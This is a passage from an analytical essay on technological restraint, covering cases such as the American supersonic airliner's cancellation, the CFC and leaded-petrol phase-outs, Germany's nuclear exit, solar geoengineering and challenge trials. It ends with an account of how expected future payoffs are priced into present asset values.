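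The main criticism is that too little is known about the risk. Asimov Press notes that the words "may" and "possible" appear hundreds of times in the technical report that accompanied the warning. British government advisers have pointed out that the reversed structure hiding a mirror bacterium from the immune system might also make it worse at infecting cells. This is the prediction side of Collingridge's dilemma, and building a mirror bacterium to observe the harm would create the risk that the warning was meant to prevent.

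Researchers can still test parts of the argument, for example by exposing immune cells to mirror molecules or by measuring how well ordinary bacteria grow on the few nutrients that a mirror bacterium could use. The warning against creating mirror organisms allows for this, since it applies only "in the absence of compelling evidence for reassurance".

### Outgrown rules and rules abandoned for gain

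People outgrow a rule when they learn that the harm it was meant to prevent is smaller than they feared. They abandon it for gain when they expect the same harm as before but would now benefit more from breaking the rule. Abandoning a rule for gain is not always wrong, since the new benefit may be larger than the harm, but it matters who receives the benefit and who bears the harm.

Anyone with an interest in ending a rule has a reason to say that people have outgrown it. Four questions help to check this:

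- **Did the evidence come first?** If officials decide to relax a rule and then commission the studies that support the decision, the studies did not cause it.
- **Does the change match the evidence?** Evidence about one organism justifies looser rules for that organism and close relatives, whatever companies would like to use.
- **Do people who gain nothing agree?** Safety specialists with no stake in the work are better witnesses than the researchers or investors waiting to start.
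- **Would bad news tighten the rule again?** If officials have stopped looking for harm, or would ignore it, the evidence was probably not what persuaded them.

The evidence on recombinant DNA is mixed, but it suggests that the limits were relaxed because scientists had learned more. The Falmouth specialists reached their conclusion before the NIH published its proposal to revise the rules, and the revisions mostly matched what the specialists knew about E. coli K-12.

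The 14-day rule is different because the main objection to longer experiments is moral. No experiment could show that growing embryos to day 28 is safer than Warnock's committee thought, and embryos at day 15 are the same as they were in 1984. If Parliament extends the limit, it will be largely because scientists can now learn something by studying embryos beyond day 14. That would be closer to abandoning a rule for gain, although the gain would be medical knowledge that might benefit patients.

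Parliament might also extend the limit because moral views have changed. A survey could help separate the two causes by asking people whether they would accept 28 days even if the extra two weeks produced no new treatments. If many said yes, their view of the embryo would have changed, but if most accepted the extension only when told of new treatments, the expected benefit would be the better explanation.

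Scientists have time to decide what evidence would count as reassurance about mirror life before anyone has a profitable organism to defend. They could name the experiments that would have to come out well and ask people outside the field to judge the results. If a company later asked for permission because its mirror bacteria could make a valuable drug cheaply, regulators could check whether there was new evidence of safety or only a new commercial reason to proceed.

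## The American supersonic airliner and other programmes ended before they paid

The American supersonic transport (SST), an airliner designed to fly at nearly three times the speed of sound, already had customers and a workforce when Congress stopped funding it in 1971. Mirror life does not yet have customers, a workforce or a factory. The government had spent about a billion dollars on the SST, although no prototype had flown. Many of those who voted against it thought it would lose money, so the case is weaker evidence that a society can restrain a technology before the payoffs arrive than it would be if they had still expected a great deal from it.

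### A race with Concorde

Britain and France agreed in November 1962 to build a supersonic airliner, Concorde. On 4 June 1963 Juan Trippe, the head of Pan American World Airways, announced that his airline was taking options on six. The next day President Kennedy said that the American government would work with industry to build a better one.

The economic case looked weak from the start. According to *The Supersonic Transport*, a 1970s chapter critical of the aircraft, Kennedy's proposal used market estimates from the Stanford Research Institute, which had found "no economic justification" for the programme. Officials went ahead mainly because they feared losing the market and some prestige to foreign rivals. But Kennedy told Congress that it might have to change or end the programme if engineers could not solve the technical problems, if the aircraft could not pay its way, or if its sonic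 booms disturbed the public too much.

He wanted the government to spend no more than $750 million and the manufacturers to pay at least a quarter of the development costs. The manufacturers objected, which Heppenheimer (1999), in *The Space Shuttle Decision*, takes to mean that they expected to lose money. Companies have a reason to ask for a bigger subsidy even when they expect a profit, but in 1966 Boeing raised about a billion dollars privately for its 747 jumbo jet, and nobody seriously proposed financing the SST that way. The government ended up paying 90 per cent of the development costs.

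At the end of 1966 the Federal Aviation Agency (FAA, later the Federal Aviation Administration) chose a Boeing design whose wings would spread for take-off and sweep back for supersonic flight. The machinery that moved the wings was too heavy. HistoryNet reports that estimates of the aircraft's weight rose from 450,000 to 675,000 pounds by 1967. Boeing gave up the moving wing in 1968. The FAA could then accept a smaller, less economical aircraft, accept a larger one with a stronger sonic boom, or cancel the programme. It chose the larger one, and an unnamed official told the *New York Times* that the government was "all-out for economics now and to hell with the boom". At 750,000 pounds, the aircraft weighed more than twice Kennedy's limit.

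Twenty-six airlines had ordered 122 of the aircraft, although these orders were closer to reserved places in a queue than to firm purchases. The government was to recover its money through a royalty on each sale. *The Closing of the Aviation Frontier*, in Invention & Technology, recounts that William Magruder, who ran the programme, said 300 sales would repay the planned federal outlay of $1.3 billion and 500 would bring a profit of $1 billion. The 122 orders were about two fifths of the number needed to break even. Representative Jack Brooks told the House, in the Congressional Record (1971), that the government would recover its investment only from an aircraft that met certain criteria, such as titanium construction and a cruising speed of at least 2.2 times the speed of sound.

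### Fuel, noise and ozone

Laurence Moss, an engineer who had worked at the Department of Transportation, told Congress that a supersonic transport (SST) would burn about twice as much fuel per seat-mile as a 747. The department replied, in effect, that speed made up for this, since multiplying each aircraft's speed by its number of seats made the SST twice as productive as the 747. But a faster aircraft takes just as long to load, taxi and service, and the SST had a shorter range and almost no room for cargo. Fifteen prominent economists, from Milton Friedman on the right to John Kenneth Galbraith on the left, published statements opposing the SST.

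The airliner's sales depended heavily on whether the public would accept its sonic boom. An aircraft flying faster than sound trails a shock wave, which people hear as a bang across a strip up to 50 miles wide. In 1964 the FAA and the Air Force tested public tolerance by flying fighters over Oklahoma City, producing eight booms a day for months. The share of residents who said they could live with the booms fell from 90 to 73 per cent, and nearly 5,000 people filed damage claims. The test probably understated the problem, because many residents worked in aviation, the booms were weaker than an SST's would have been, and none came at night.

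Boeing and the FAA estimated that 500 SSTs would sell if they could fly supersonically only over water, and up to 1,200 if they could do so anywhere. At $40 million each, the difference was up to $28 billion in sales. In 1967 the physicist William Shurcliff founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom, which he ran from home in the evenings. He sent newspapers maps of the "bang zones" that regular flights would create.

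The possible damage to the upper atmosphere emerged later. In May 1970 Russell Train, the chairman of President Nixon's Council on Environmental Quality, testified that 500 supersonic airliners might in time raise the amount of water vapour in part of the stratosphere by 50 to 100 per cent. That could warm the Earth's surface and destroy some of the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. A year later, according to a wire report in the Battle Creek Enquirer, the chemist Harold Johnston warned that the engines' exhaust gases would speed up the destruction of ozone.

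Sonic booms were easier to foresee than harm to the stratosphere. People had heard booms from military aircraft years before any SST could fly, but nobody could observe a fleet's effect on the stratosphere without building the fleet. By the mid-1970s scientists thought that water vapour mattered less than Train had feared and that nitrogen oxides in the exhaust mattered more.

### The votes

Nixon commissioned two reviews of the programme in 1969. Both were unfavourable, and the second, by a panel under the physicist Richard Garwin, recommended ending it. Nixon continued the programme anyway, saying he wanted the United States to keep leading the world in air transport. Congress approved the funding by a wide margin that December, but support then fell quickly.

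| Date | Chamber | For the SST | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| **17 December 1969** | Senate | 58 | 22 |
| **3 December 1970** | Senate | 41 | 52 |
| **18 March 1971** | House | 204 | 215 |
| **24 March 1971** | Senate | 46 | 51 |
| **12 May 1971** | House | 201 | 195 |
| **19 May 1971** | Senate | 37 | 58 |

The December 1970 vote struck out $289.9 million, according to Voteview, a database of congressional votes. Negotiators from the two chambers put the money back, but the Senate blocked their agreement on 29 December, according to Eno Center for Transportation's *FY 1971 DOT Appropriations Act* (2023). A compromise kept the programme going until the end of March 1971, when both chambers voted to stop it.

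According to League of Conservation Voters' *SST II*, the House voted in May to revive the programme with money that a spending bill had included for closing it down. Boeing's chairman, William Allen, then said that a restart would cost between $500 million and $1 billion. The Senate struck out the money a week later. The vote was 58 to 37 according to the roll call in Voteview's *92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 54* and a Reuters report from the time, The Press' *S.S.T. Vote* (1971), although HistoryNet gives it as 58 to 39. The Senate then approved payments to the manufacturers and airlines by 92 to 3.

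### What changed members' minds

For *Congress and the supersonic transport, 1960-1971*, Bell (1974) sent questionnaires to nearly 400 members of Congress and was especially interested in those who had switched sides. He concluded that neither the economic nor the environmental arguments alone could have defeated the aircraft. His evidence is weakened by the fact that politicians explaining an old vote may give a respectable reason instead of the real one.

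Other accounts suggest how the two arguments worked together. *The Supersonic Transport* holds that noise and pollution brought the aircraft to national attention, but that Congress withdrew its support mainly because it had better uses for the money. An aide to Senator Warren Magnuson of Washington, Boeing's home state, said that trading favours wins votes on small matters but fails when the whole country is watching. In 1967 Magnuson had boasted that he could have taken half of the 19 opposing votes if he had needed them, but he could no longer do so after environmental groups made the SST an issue in the 1970 elections.

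The supersonic transport (SST) programme had supporters with something to lose well before the aircraft could carry passengers. Boeing had a contract, and about 13,000 people had jobs. Most voters had so far only paid for the programme. The Department of Transportation sent members of Congress a map of the subcontracts each state could expect. George Eads, an economist at Princeton, answered with a map showing that all but a few states would pay more in taxes than they would receive.

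### Would more money and more jobs have saved it?

American Heritage (2000) suggests that the SST's defenders might have won if the government had already spent more money and more jobs had been at stake. Part of the reason is that spending reduces the cost that remains. An aircraft that will cost $5 billion and bring $4 billion of benefits is not worth starting. But once the government has spent $3 billion, finishing costs only $2 billion more and still brings $4 billion of benefits, so it is worthwhile. A project can therefore become harder to stop as it nears completion, even if everyone correctly ignores the money already spent.

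The votes do not fit the claim very well. Between December 1969 and May 1971, the government spent more on the SST and unemployment around Seattle reached 14 per cent, but support for the aircraft in the Senate fell by 21 votes. Time's *How the SST Died* notes that Hubert Humphrey voted against the funding in March 1971, although he owed a great deal to the labour unions, which wanted it. Talk of jobs also did the programme some harm, because it made observers suspect that the SST had become welfare for aerospace companies.

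Jobs may help explain why the House changed its mind in May. In his *Statement About House Approval Funds for the Supersonic Transport Program* (The American Presidency Project), Nixon praised the House for acting on behalf of thousands of workers. That summer the same Congress agreed to guarantee $250 million of loans to Lockheed, whose L-1011 airliner was already flying. The guarantee passed by only three votes in the House and one in the Senate, so the L-1011's more advanced stage may well have made the difference. But other differences may also have mattered, since a guarantee costs taxpayers nothing if the company repays its loans, and the L-1011 flew below the speed of sound and made no sonic boom.

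Concorde is the more natural comparison. It first flew in March 1969, and by 1971 Britain and France had spent far more on it than the Americans had on the SST. But a legal commitment had already made Concorde hard to stop by 1964, five years before its first flight. A new British government wanted to withdraw that year, but the treaty with France had no exit clause, and ministers feared that France would take them to court.

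Pan American and TWA dropped their options on Concorde in 1973. Only British Airways and Air France, both state-owned, bought the aircraft, and the factories built 16 for airline use. The British and French governments never recovered billions of dollars in development costs, so taxpayers bore the loss. British Airways later reported operating profits from Concorde, but it had paid very little for its fleet.

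Najeeb Halaby, who had persuaded Kennedy to back the SST, later concluded that it would have been "a financial disaster for all concerned". But he had the benefit of hindsight. Oil prices roughly quadrupled in 1973 and 1974, which no senator could have counted on in 1971.

### Expecting less is not restraint

A programme can end because people come to expect less from it. In that case they have not given up anything they still wanted, just as investors are not exercising restraint when AI share prices fall.

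Magruder's sales figures illustrate the difference. If each sale brought in the same royalty, 122 sales would return about $530 million of the government's $1.3 billion, a loss of about $770 million. An official who thought at the outset that 500 sales and 122 sales were equally likely would have expected a gain of about $115 million, which is half of the $1 billion gain from 500 sales minus half of the $770 million loss from 122. If the chance of 500 sales then fell to one in five, he would expect a loss of about $415 million and could cancel the aircraft for that reason alone, even if he didn't care about sonic booms.

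Nixon and the senators from Washington state still expected a lot from the SST and supported it to the end, but Congress voted it down in March 1971. Private investors were less keen, and Aviation Week (1971) reported that rumours of large sums from elsewhere died away soon after the votes. Voting against the SST was an act of restraint only for members of Congress who thought it might pay but objected to its noise or its effect on the ozone layer, since those who expected it to lose money were just being thrifty.

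If Bell is right that the economic argument was not enough by itself, the opponents needed this last group's votes. That would make the SST partly a case of restraint, though a weaker one than the billion dollars suggests. It would probably fail AI Impacts' test, because expected losses did so much to end the programme.

By 1969 the government's own reviewers thought that all three of Kennedy's grounds for changing or ending the programme applied or soon would, but it continued for two more years. Falling expectations alone do not end a programme if the people who benefit from the spending also decide whether it continues.

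### The ban on supersonic flight over land

In 1969, Nixon's transportation secretary tried to calm critics by promising that the SST would not fly at supersonic speed over the United States. In 1973, when there was no longer an American supersonic airliner to sell, the FAA banned all civil aircraft from doing so without special permission. By Boeing's estimates, the company could have lost 700 sales if such a rule had come a few years earlier.

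The ban did affect Concorde, which began flying to Washington in 1976. For a time Braniff, an American airline, flew Concordes between Washington and Dallas, but had to keep them just below the speed of sound. No American manufacturer had a supersonic airliner, so nobody had much reason to fight the ban. The ban may also have discouraged manufacturers from building one, because few companies would invest in a supersonic airliner that had to slow down between New York and Los Angeles.

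That changed when companies began to develop new supersonic aircraft. In January 2025 Boom Supersonic, an American company, flew a small test aircraft faster than sound over California and said that no sonic boom had reached the ground. When an aircraft flies at the right height and only slightly faster than sound, warmer air below it bends the shock wave upwards before it reaches the ground. Boom had early orders from several airlines for a full-sized airliner but had not built one.

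On 6 June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban within 180 days and to adopt an interim noise standard. A president cannot repeal a federal regulation by order alone, so the FAA had to go through rulemaking. The order gave it 18 months, until December 2026, to propose a permanent noise standard, and another six months to issue the final rule.

The reversal happened partly because the old rule was outdated. In 1973 the FAA banned a speed because it could not then separate speed from noise, and a good noise standard would protect people on the ground just as well. Regulators will keep the purpose of the 1973 rule if they base the noise limit on tests of what people under the flight path will accept, but they will have given up the rule for gain if they choose whatever level the first new airliner happens to meet.

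The ban on civil supersonic flight over land stood for 52 years, but for most of that time hardly anyone had a reason to break it. The hope of a payoff was enough for Trump to order its repeal before any airline had earned money from the new aircraft.

### A nuclear aircraft, a nuclear rocket and a particle collider

Three other American programmes ended after comparable spending. The first was an attempt to build a nuclear-powered bomber that could stay in the air for days without refuelling. Work began in 1946. Kennedy cancelled it in March 1961, after the government had spent about $1 billion, and told Congress that a militarily useful aircraft was still a remote prospect. A converted bomber had carried a working reactor on 47 flights, but the reactor never powered the aircraft. Engineers could not make shielding that protected the crew and was light enough for a useful bomber, and long-range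 missiles were about to do much of the same job. People also worried about crashes, but the programme's poor prospects were reason enough to stop.

The engineers who developed the nuclear rocket largely succeeded. Its reactor heated hydrogen and expelled it through a nozzle, which gave about twice as much push from each kilogram of propellant as the best chemical rockets. In 1967 engineers in Nevada ran a reactor at full power for an hour. The government had spent about $1.4 billion by January 1973, when the Nixon administration ended the programme. The rocket was mainly meant to take astronauts to Mars, and Nixon had declined to send them. Its expected value fell because nobody was going to use it.

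The Superconducting Super Collider was to be an 87-kilometre ring under Texas in which physicists would collide protons to look for new particles. Congress cancelled it in October 1993, after the government had spent about $2 billion and workers had dug more than 20 kilometres of tunnel. Estimates of the total cost had risen from $4.4 billion in 1987 to about $11 billion. Members complained about poor management, the federal deficit and how little other countries had contributed. The end of the Cold War had also made scientific prestige seem less urgent.

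None of these programmes ended mainly because of harm to outsiders, so they are weak evidence of restraint. They are better evidence that a billion dollars and thousands of jobs do not guarantee a technology's survival. All three, like the SST, depended on public money that Congress had to approve repeatedly. Each approval of the SST's funding needed both chambers, so its opponents could stop it by winning a vote in one.

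The collider comes closest to a sacrifice, because physicists expected as much from it in 1993 as they had at the start. They were probably right. In 2012 researchers at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, used a less powerful machine to find the Higgs boson, one of the particles the collider's designers had hoped to find. But Congress, rather than the physicists, chose to give the collider up, and most members had never expected to get much out of it.

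## Technologies given up despite large or proven value

Governments can give up a technology even after it has proved its value. People had used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), leaded petrol and German nuclear power for decades before governments gave them up, whereas the American supersonic airliner never carried a passenger.

People have held back solar geoengineering and human challenge trials, though by some estimates each could have been worth trillions of dollars. These cases suggest that restraint isn't limited to technologies of modest value, such as blinding lasers.

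### CFCs and the Montreal Protocol

Chemists at General Motors developed CFCs in the late 1920s as refrigerants that neither burned nor poisoned people. Manufacturers later used them in aerosol sprays and insulating foam, and to clean electronic parts. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs rise to the stratosphere and release chlorine there, and that a single chlorine atom could destroy many ozone molecules.

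By 1988 DuPont, the biggest producer of CFCs, was selling $600 million worth a year, about a quarter of the world's supply, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*. That implies a world market of about $2.4 billion. Users had far more at stake, since more than $135 billion of American equipment ran on CFCs (Los Angeles Times, 1990).

DuPont at first fought limits on CFCs. In 1975 a spokesman warned that industries connected with CFCs contributed $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed 200,000 people. The United States banned CFCs in aerosol cans in 1978 anyway, after some large consumer companies had already dropped them. In 1986 DuPont came out in favour of an international limit, and a year later governments signed the Montreal Protocol.

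*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) attributes this change of mind largely to DuPont's commercial interests. The aerosol ban had left American producers with too many factories, and the real price of CFCs stayed flat for more than a decade. DuPont's chemists had identified several substitutes by the late 1970s, but these were either toxic or too expensive to compete with CFCs. The company expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of the most common CFCs and to face less competition. Only governments could create that market, by limiting CFCs. DuPont said in September 1986 that alternatives could be on sale in volume in about five years if there were incentives to produce them.

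A limit on output can also raise producers' profits before they sell any substitute. Suppose they make 100 tonnes of a chemical at $900 a tonne and sell it at $1,000 a tonne, for a profit of $10,000. If a treaty halves their output and the price rises to $1,500, their profit rises to $30,000. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) considered fees and auctions to recover such gains (Los Angeles Times, *EPA Urges Curbs on Profits From Ozone Treaty*), and Congress later imposed a tax for the same purpose.

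Users bore most of the cost, but it was spread across many people. If a $600 refrigerator contains $1 of CFCs, a substitute at ten times the price adds $9, or 1.5 per cent. Replacing or adapting old equipment cost more. *The High Cost Of Cool*, a critical study by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, estimated the cost for American refrigeration and air conditioning at $44.5 billion to $99.4 billion over ten years. Even the higher figure is less than $40 a year for each American.

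Governments started with a partial limit and tightened it. In 1987 they agreed to halve CFC use by 1998, and in 1990 to end production by 2000. Developed countries then brought their date forward to the end of 1995, while developing countries had until 2010 (SARDC's *Summary of Montreal Protocol Control Measures*). Falkner (2005) argues that the 1987 agreement was only a partial solution and that later developments transformed it. In March 1988 DuPont's chairman was still saying that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. Three weeks later, after scientists had reported unexpectedly large ozone losses over populated areas, the company called for a complete phase-out.

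By 2011 the treaty's members had cut their use of ozone-depleting substances by about 98 per cent, according to UNEP's *Success in the making* (2012). In 2018 scientists discovered that someone was still making one of the banned CFCs, and later traced much of the new emissions to eastern China. Those emissions fell again within a few years.

### Leaded petrol

General Motors also developed leaded petrol. In 1921 its engineers found that the compound tetraethyl lead stopped "knocking", the uneven burning that limits an engine's power. The fuel went on sale in Ohio in 1923. The next year five workers died of lead poisoning at a New Jersey refinery, and in 1925 the makers suspended sales. A government committee then found no good grounds for a ban, and sales resumed in 1926. Although the deaths occurred while the fuel was still new, the suspension lasted only about a year.

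The later campaign succeeded partly because the car industry, which had introduced leaded petrol, came to need petrol without lead. To meet the limits on other pollutants in the Clean Air Act of 1970, American car makers fitted catalytic converters from the 1975 models onwards, and lead ruins these converters. The EPA also made refiners reduce the lead in the leaded petrol they still sold. Between 1976 and 1980 the average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by more than a third, roughly in step with the amount of lead going into petrol. That made it much harder to argue that the lead in petrol was harmless.

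Drivers gave up very little when leaded gasoline was withdrawn, because refiners had other ways to prevent knocking, at a cost of a cent or two a gallon. The United States ended sales for road vehicles in 1996, and most of Europe and Africa followed in the next ten years. The companies that made the lead additive had no comparable product to switch to, and one of them, Innospec, pleaded guilty in 2010 to bribing Indonesian officials in order to keep selling it. Algeria was the last country to stop, in July 2021, 98 years after the first sale. Many small piston aircraft still burn leaded fuel, because it has been hard to find a replacement that suits all their engines.

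### Nuclear power in Germany

Nuclear plants supplied more than a fifth of Germany's electricity in 2010. That year Angela Merkel's government extended their operating lives, undoing much of an earlier phase-out plan. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima plant in Japan, and within months the German parliament voted to close every reactor by the end of 2022. The last three stayed open until 15 April 2023 because Russia's invasion of Ukraine had cut Germany's gas supply.

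These reactors could still make money. In the nuclear study of AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger cites a running cost of $29 per megawatt-hour for an existing American plant. German wholesale electricity sold for about €95 per megawatt-hour in 2023, so German reactors would have covered their running costs even at twice the American figure. In 2021 the German government agreed to pay the four owners about €2.4 billion in compensation.

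The public also bore losses from the closures. Heninger reports an estimate by Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha that closing about half of the plants added $1.6 billion a year in operating costs and $1.8 billion in climate damage. The closures also caused an estimated 1,100 deaths a year from air pollution, because fossil-fuel power stations filled much of the gap. The estimated benefit from less nuclear waste and a lower risk of accidents was $0.2 billion a year, so the costs were 17 times the benefit even without the deaths. A voter who dreaded a nuclear accident would put the benefit much higher, though, and nobody can use a market price to show that this voter is wrong.

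Parliament set the closing date more than eleven years ahead, so the owners ran down their fuel, let staff retire and skipped a major safety review. Keeping the reactors open beyond April 2023 would have required new spending, which made the final shutdown cheaper. Much of what parliament gave up in 2011 was therefore future benefit, even though the plants were already running.

Countries that depended less on nuclear power seem to have found it easier to give up. Italy got only a few per cent of its electricity from nuclear power when voters turned against it in 1987, a year after the Chernobyl disaster, and had closed all four of its plants by 1990. Sweden decided after a referendum in 1980 to close its reactors by 2010, but they came to supply over 40 per cent of its electricity, and it dropped the deadline after closing only two. France gets about 70 per cent of its electricity from nuclear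 power and has never seriously tried to do without it. These countries differ in many other ways, but the pattern fits the claim about payoffs.

### Countries that changed their minds

In May 2025 the Belgian parliament voted 102 to 8 to repeal a 2003 law that required the country to close its nuclear reactors and banned new ones. Ministers wanted a secure energy supply, stable prices and lower carbon emissions. Three reactors still closed that year, partly because their owner, Engie, did not want to keep running them.

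Taiwan shut its last nuclear reactor on 17 May 2025, four days after its parliament had voted to allow longer licences. In August about 74 per cent of voters in a referendum supported a restart, but too few people voted for the result to count. Supporters pointed out that Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel, which China could cut off with a blockade, and that its chip factories need a great deal of power. The Swiss government proposed in August 2025 to lift its ban on new nuclear plants, citing rising demand and an uncertain supply. Italy's government approved a bill that year to bring nuclear power back, for much the same reasons. In January 2026 the owner of the Fukushima plant restarted one of its other reactors for the first time since the disaster.

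Some of these governments mentioned safer reactor designs, but most of their reasons concerned the drawbacks of doing without nuclear power. Gas had become expensive and unreliable after 2022, and they expected data centres to need more electricity. Germany has not followed and could not easily do so, because its former plants are being dismantled. A country that changes its mind after dismantling its plants has to build a new nuclear industry, so staying out is now easier than returning.

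### Solar geoengineering

In the most discussed form of solar geoengineering, aircraft would spread fine particles in the stratosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the Earth. In the geoengineering study of AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), Heninger estimated the direct cost at $1 billion to $10 billion a year and the benefit to the world at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. He based the benefit on the damage expected from climate change, assuming that the particles would prevent most of it.

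Estimates of that damage vary widely. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change* (Bilal and Känzig, 2026) finds that one degree of warming reduces world output by more than 20 per cent in the long run, about ten times earlier estimates. With world output at roughly $110 trillion a year, that would be over $20 trillion for each degree, twice the top of Heninger's range. AEI's *The promise of geoengineering* cites a direct cost of $18 billion a year for each degree avoided, which is well above Heninger's figure but still tiny compared with the benefit.

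The biggest assumption is that governments would keep the programme going. If they stopped suddenly, the warming the particles had offset would arrive within years. *Economic assessment of SRM under sociopolitical and geophysical tipping dynamics* treats this as the central risk. Suppose a programme is worth $2 trillion if it lasts and costs $20 trillion if it collapses. Its expected value is $0.9 trillion if the chance of collapse is 5 per cent, but minus $0.2 trillion if the chance is 10 per cent.

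No one would collect all of the trillions, either. Heninger estimated the net benefit to a large country at about $10 billion a year, based on what such countries spend on climate policy and expect to gain from it. That is 0.1% to 1% of his estimate for the world.

Scientists did the most to hold back solar geoengineering. Until 2006 they treated it as taboo and published only one or two papers on it a year. Then Paul Crutzen, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, wrote in favour of research, and by 2009 there were more than 50 papers a year. Outdoor experiments remained rare. Heninger counted two attempts to test the method in the stratosphere between 2010 and 2023, and neither went ahead. Most climate scientists opposed such work, public funders followed their advice, and environmental groups campaigned against individual projects.

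Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, notes that opponents of solar geoengineering object to experiments because nobody has shown that the method is safe, which nobody can do without experiments. He is not surprised that no country has used it, though, because it would take effect within months or years and the costs of warming are not yet very high. A government can wait until it needs the technology, so not using it today is only weak evidence of restraint.

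The restraint on solar geoengineering research is now under more pressure. Geoengineering Monitor's *Geoengineering the stratosphere* reports that Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has set up a £57 million fund for the field. Meanwhile, Tennessee and Florida have banned its use (American Academy of Arts and Sciences, 2026), although nobody can yet do it on a large scale.

### Human challenge trials

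Challenge trials are fast because researchers infect the volunteers instead of waiting for them to catch the disease. Heninger (AI Impacts, 2023) estimated that a Covid challenge trial would have taken two months instead of the four that ordinary trials took, so vaccines could have arrived two months earlier. He started from an estimate that the pandemic cost the United States $10 trillion to $22 trillion and killed 1.1 million to 1.4 million people there. He spread these losses evenly over 25 months, which gives $0.8 trillion to $1.8 trillion and about 100,000 deaths for two months. To estimate worldwide losses, he multiplied the money by four and the deaths by six.

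This assumes that a vaccine two months earlier would have removed two average months of the pandemic. Heninger also compared American deaths in the years before and after vaccines arrived. That gave 10,000 fewer deaths a month, or 20,000 for the two months, about a fifth of his other figure. He thinks both estimates are probably too low.

The two-month saving is also doubtful. Researchers must first make a safe supply of the virus and find the right dose, which Heninger says usually takes 12 to 18 months and at least eight. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, so even eight months of preparation would have lasted until September. A two-month trial would then have ended in November, when Pfizer and Moderna announced the results of their ordinary trials. To save two months, researchers would have had to finish preparing by July. Heninger also considers skipping the preparation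 and exposing volunteers to sick people in March 2020, which might have saved six months, but he calls this very speculative.

The Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* reports another study, which estimated a gain of one to eight months and 720,000 to 5,760,000 years of life. Both ends of that range equal 720,000 years of life per month saved, so the range reflects uncertainty only about the time saved. In Cato Unbound's *SARS-CoV-2 Human Challenge Studies Should Not Be Permitted* (2021), the ethicist Charles Weijer complained that a supporter of the trials had given no evidence for her claims about the benefits.

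Even if the true value was a tenth of Heninger's estimate, it would still be hundreds of billions of dollars. People gave up the speed that challenge trials offered, but they did not give up the trials altogether. British researchers infected their first Covid volunteers in 2021, after several vaccines had been approved, and PharmaVoice reports that about 30 new challenge trials begin each year.

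### What made restraint possible

Three hypotheses may explain why people gave up these technologies despite their value: a substitute preserved most of the benefit, people could see the harm, or the people who benefited did not make the decision.

| | Substitute | Visible harm | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CFCs** | Good, at a modest cost | Ozone hole | Governments, with DuPont's support |
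| **Leaded petrol** | Good, at a small cost | Lead in people's blood | Governments |
| **German nuclear power** | Partial: coal, gas, wind and solar | An accident in Japan | Parliament |
| **Solar geoengineering** | Cutting emissions, at a higher cost | None yet | Scientists, funders and local authorities |
| **Challenge trials** | Ordinary trials, but slower | Past research scandals | Ethics boards and regulators |

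Substitutes best explain why a technology could be given up, at least once it was in use. Hardly anyone has wanted to go back to CFCs or leaded petrol, which had good replacements, but several governments changed their minds about giving up technologies whose replacement depended on imported gas once gas became expensive. Sometimes the prospect of limits came before the substitute. DuPont had shelved its research on replacements for CFCs by the early 1980s because nobody would buy them, and revived it when limits on CFCs looked likely. An observer in 1980 could easily have concluded that the world had no affordable way to do without CFCs.

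Visible harm also affects whether people give up a technology, but a harm's visibility is a poor guide to its size. Japan's government has confirmed one death from radiation at Fukushima, while air pollution from coal kills many more people every year without making the news. Visible harm is also not always enough. The deaths of refinery workers in 1924 stopped leaded petrol only briefly, whereas the Montreal negotiators acted before scientists had proved what caused the ozone hole.

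One explanation for giving up a valuable technology is that the people who decide are not the people who gain. This fits challenge trials best. An ethics board that approves a trial in which a volunteer dies will be blamed, but it gets little credit for a vaccine that arrives early, and researchers cannot appeal its decisions. The explanation works less well elsewhere. The Italians who voted against nuclear power in 1987 also used the electricity. DuPont had a great deal to lose from a limit on CFCs, but supported one because it expected to earn more from the substitutes.

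These cases are fairly consistent with the claim that a technology is harder to give up once it has proven useful. Germany had to compensate the owners of its reactors. The members of the Montreal Protocol set up a fund to help developing countries switch, and gave them about 15 more years to do it. The United States took more than 20 years to phase out leaded petrol. The Pentagon, by contrast, only had to cancel one contract to give up blinding lasers. Governments have still given up useful technologies when a good substitute made it easier, and Germany did so without a good substitute, despite great difficulty, because enough of its voters wanted to.

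## How expected value becomes present wealth

The main theoretical objection to the claim about timing is that owners can profit from a payoff before it arrives. If people can trade the right to a future payoff, that right has a price today. Whoever holds it loses money when a government forbids the technology, even if nobody has built it yet and users have nothing to lose.

### Pricing a payoff that may never come

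Capitalization is the process by which buyers include expected future income in the price they pay for an asset now. Suppose a company has a 10 per cent chance of developing a machine that would bring its owners $10 trillion in ten years' time, and is otherwise worthless. The expected payoff is $1 trillion. Investors will pay less than that today, because they could put their money to work elsewhere in the meantime. If similar investments return 10 per cent a year, $1 grows to about $2.59 in ten years, so the company is worth $1 trillion ÷ 2.59, or about $386 billion. In general,

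price today = probability × payoff ÷ (1 + yearly return)^years.

If the government announced a ban that everyone expected to last, the $386 billion would disappear that day, although the company had never sold anything. The amount depends heavily on how likely and how distant the payoff is. These are the values today, in billions of dollars, of the same $10 trillion:

| Chance of success | Payoff in 20 years | Payoff in 10 years | Payoff in 5 years |
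|---|---|---|---|
| **1 per cent** | 15 | 39 | 62 |
| **10 per cent** | 149 | 386 | 621 |
| **50 per cent** | 743 | 1,928 | 3,105 |

If the engineers make good progress for five years and the chance of success rises to 50 per cent, the owners' stake grows about eightfold, from $386 billion to $3.1 trillion. An early ban therefore still costs owners less than a late one, but it costs them something as soon as investors take the payoff seriously, which may be many years before the machine works.

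Milder limits cost less. A pause that delayed the payoff by five years would reduce the company's value by $146 billion, to $239 billion. A permanent ban would also cost investors less if they had already seen a 30 per cent chance of it, because they would have paid only $270 billion for the company and would lose that amount.

A share's price reflects only the money its owners expect to receive. Investors could not buy a claim on the value of the lives that an earlier Covid vaccine would have saved, for example. A technology with large public benefits and small profits may therefore have few owners who would fight for it.

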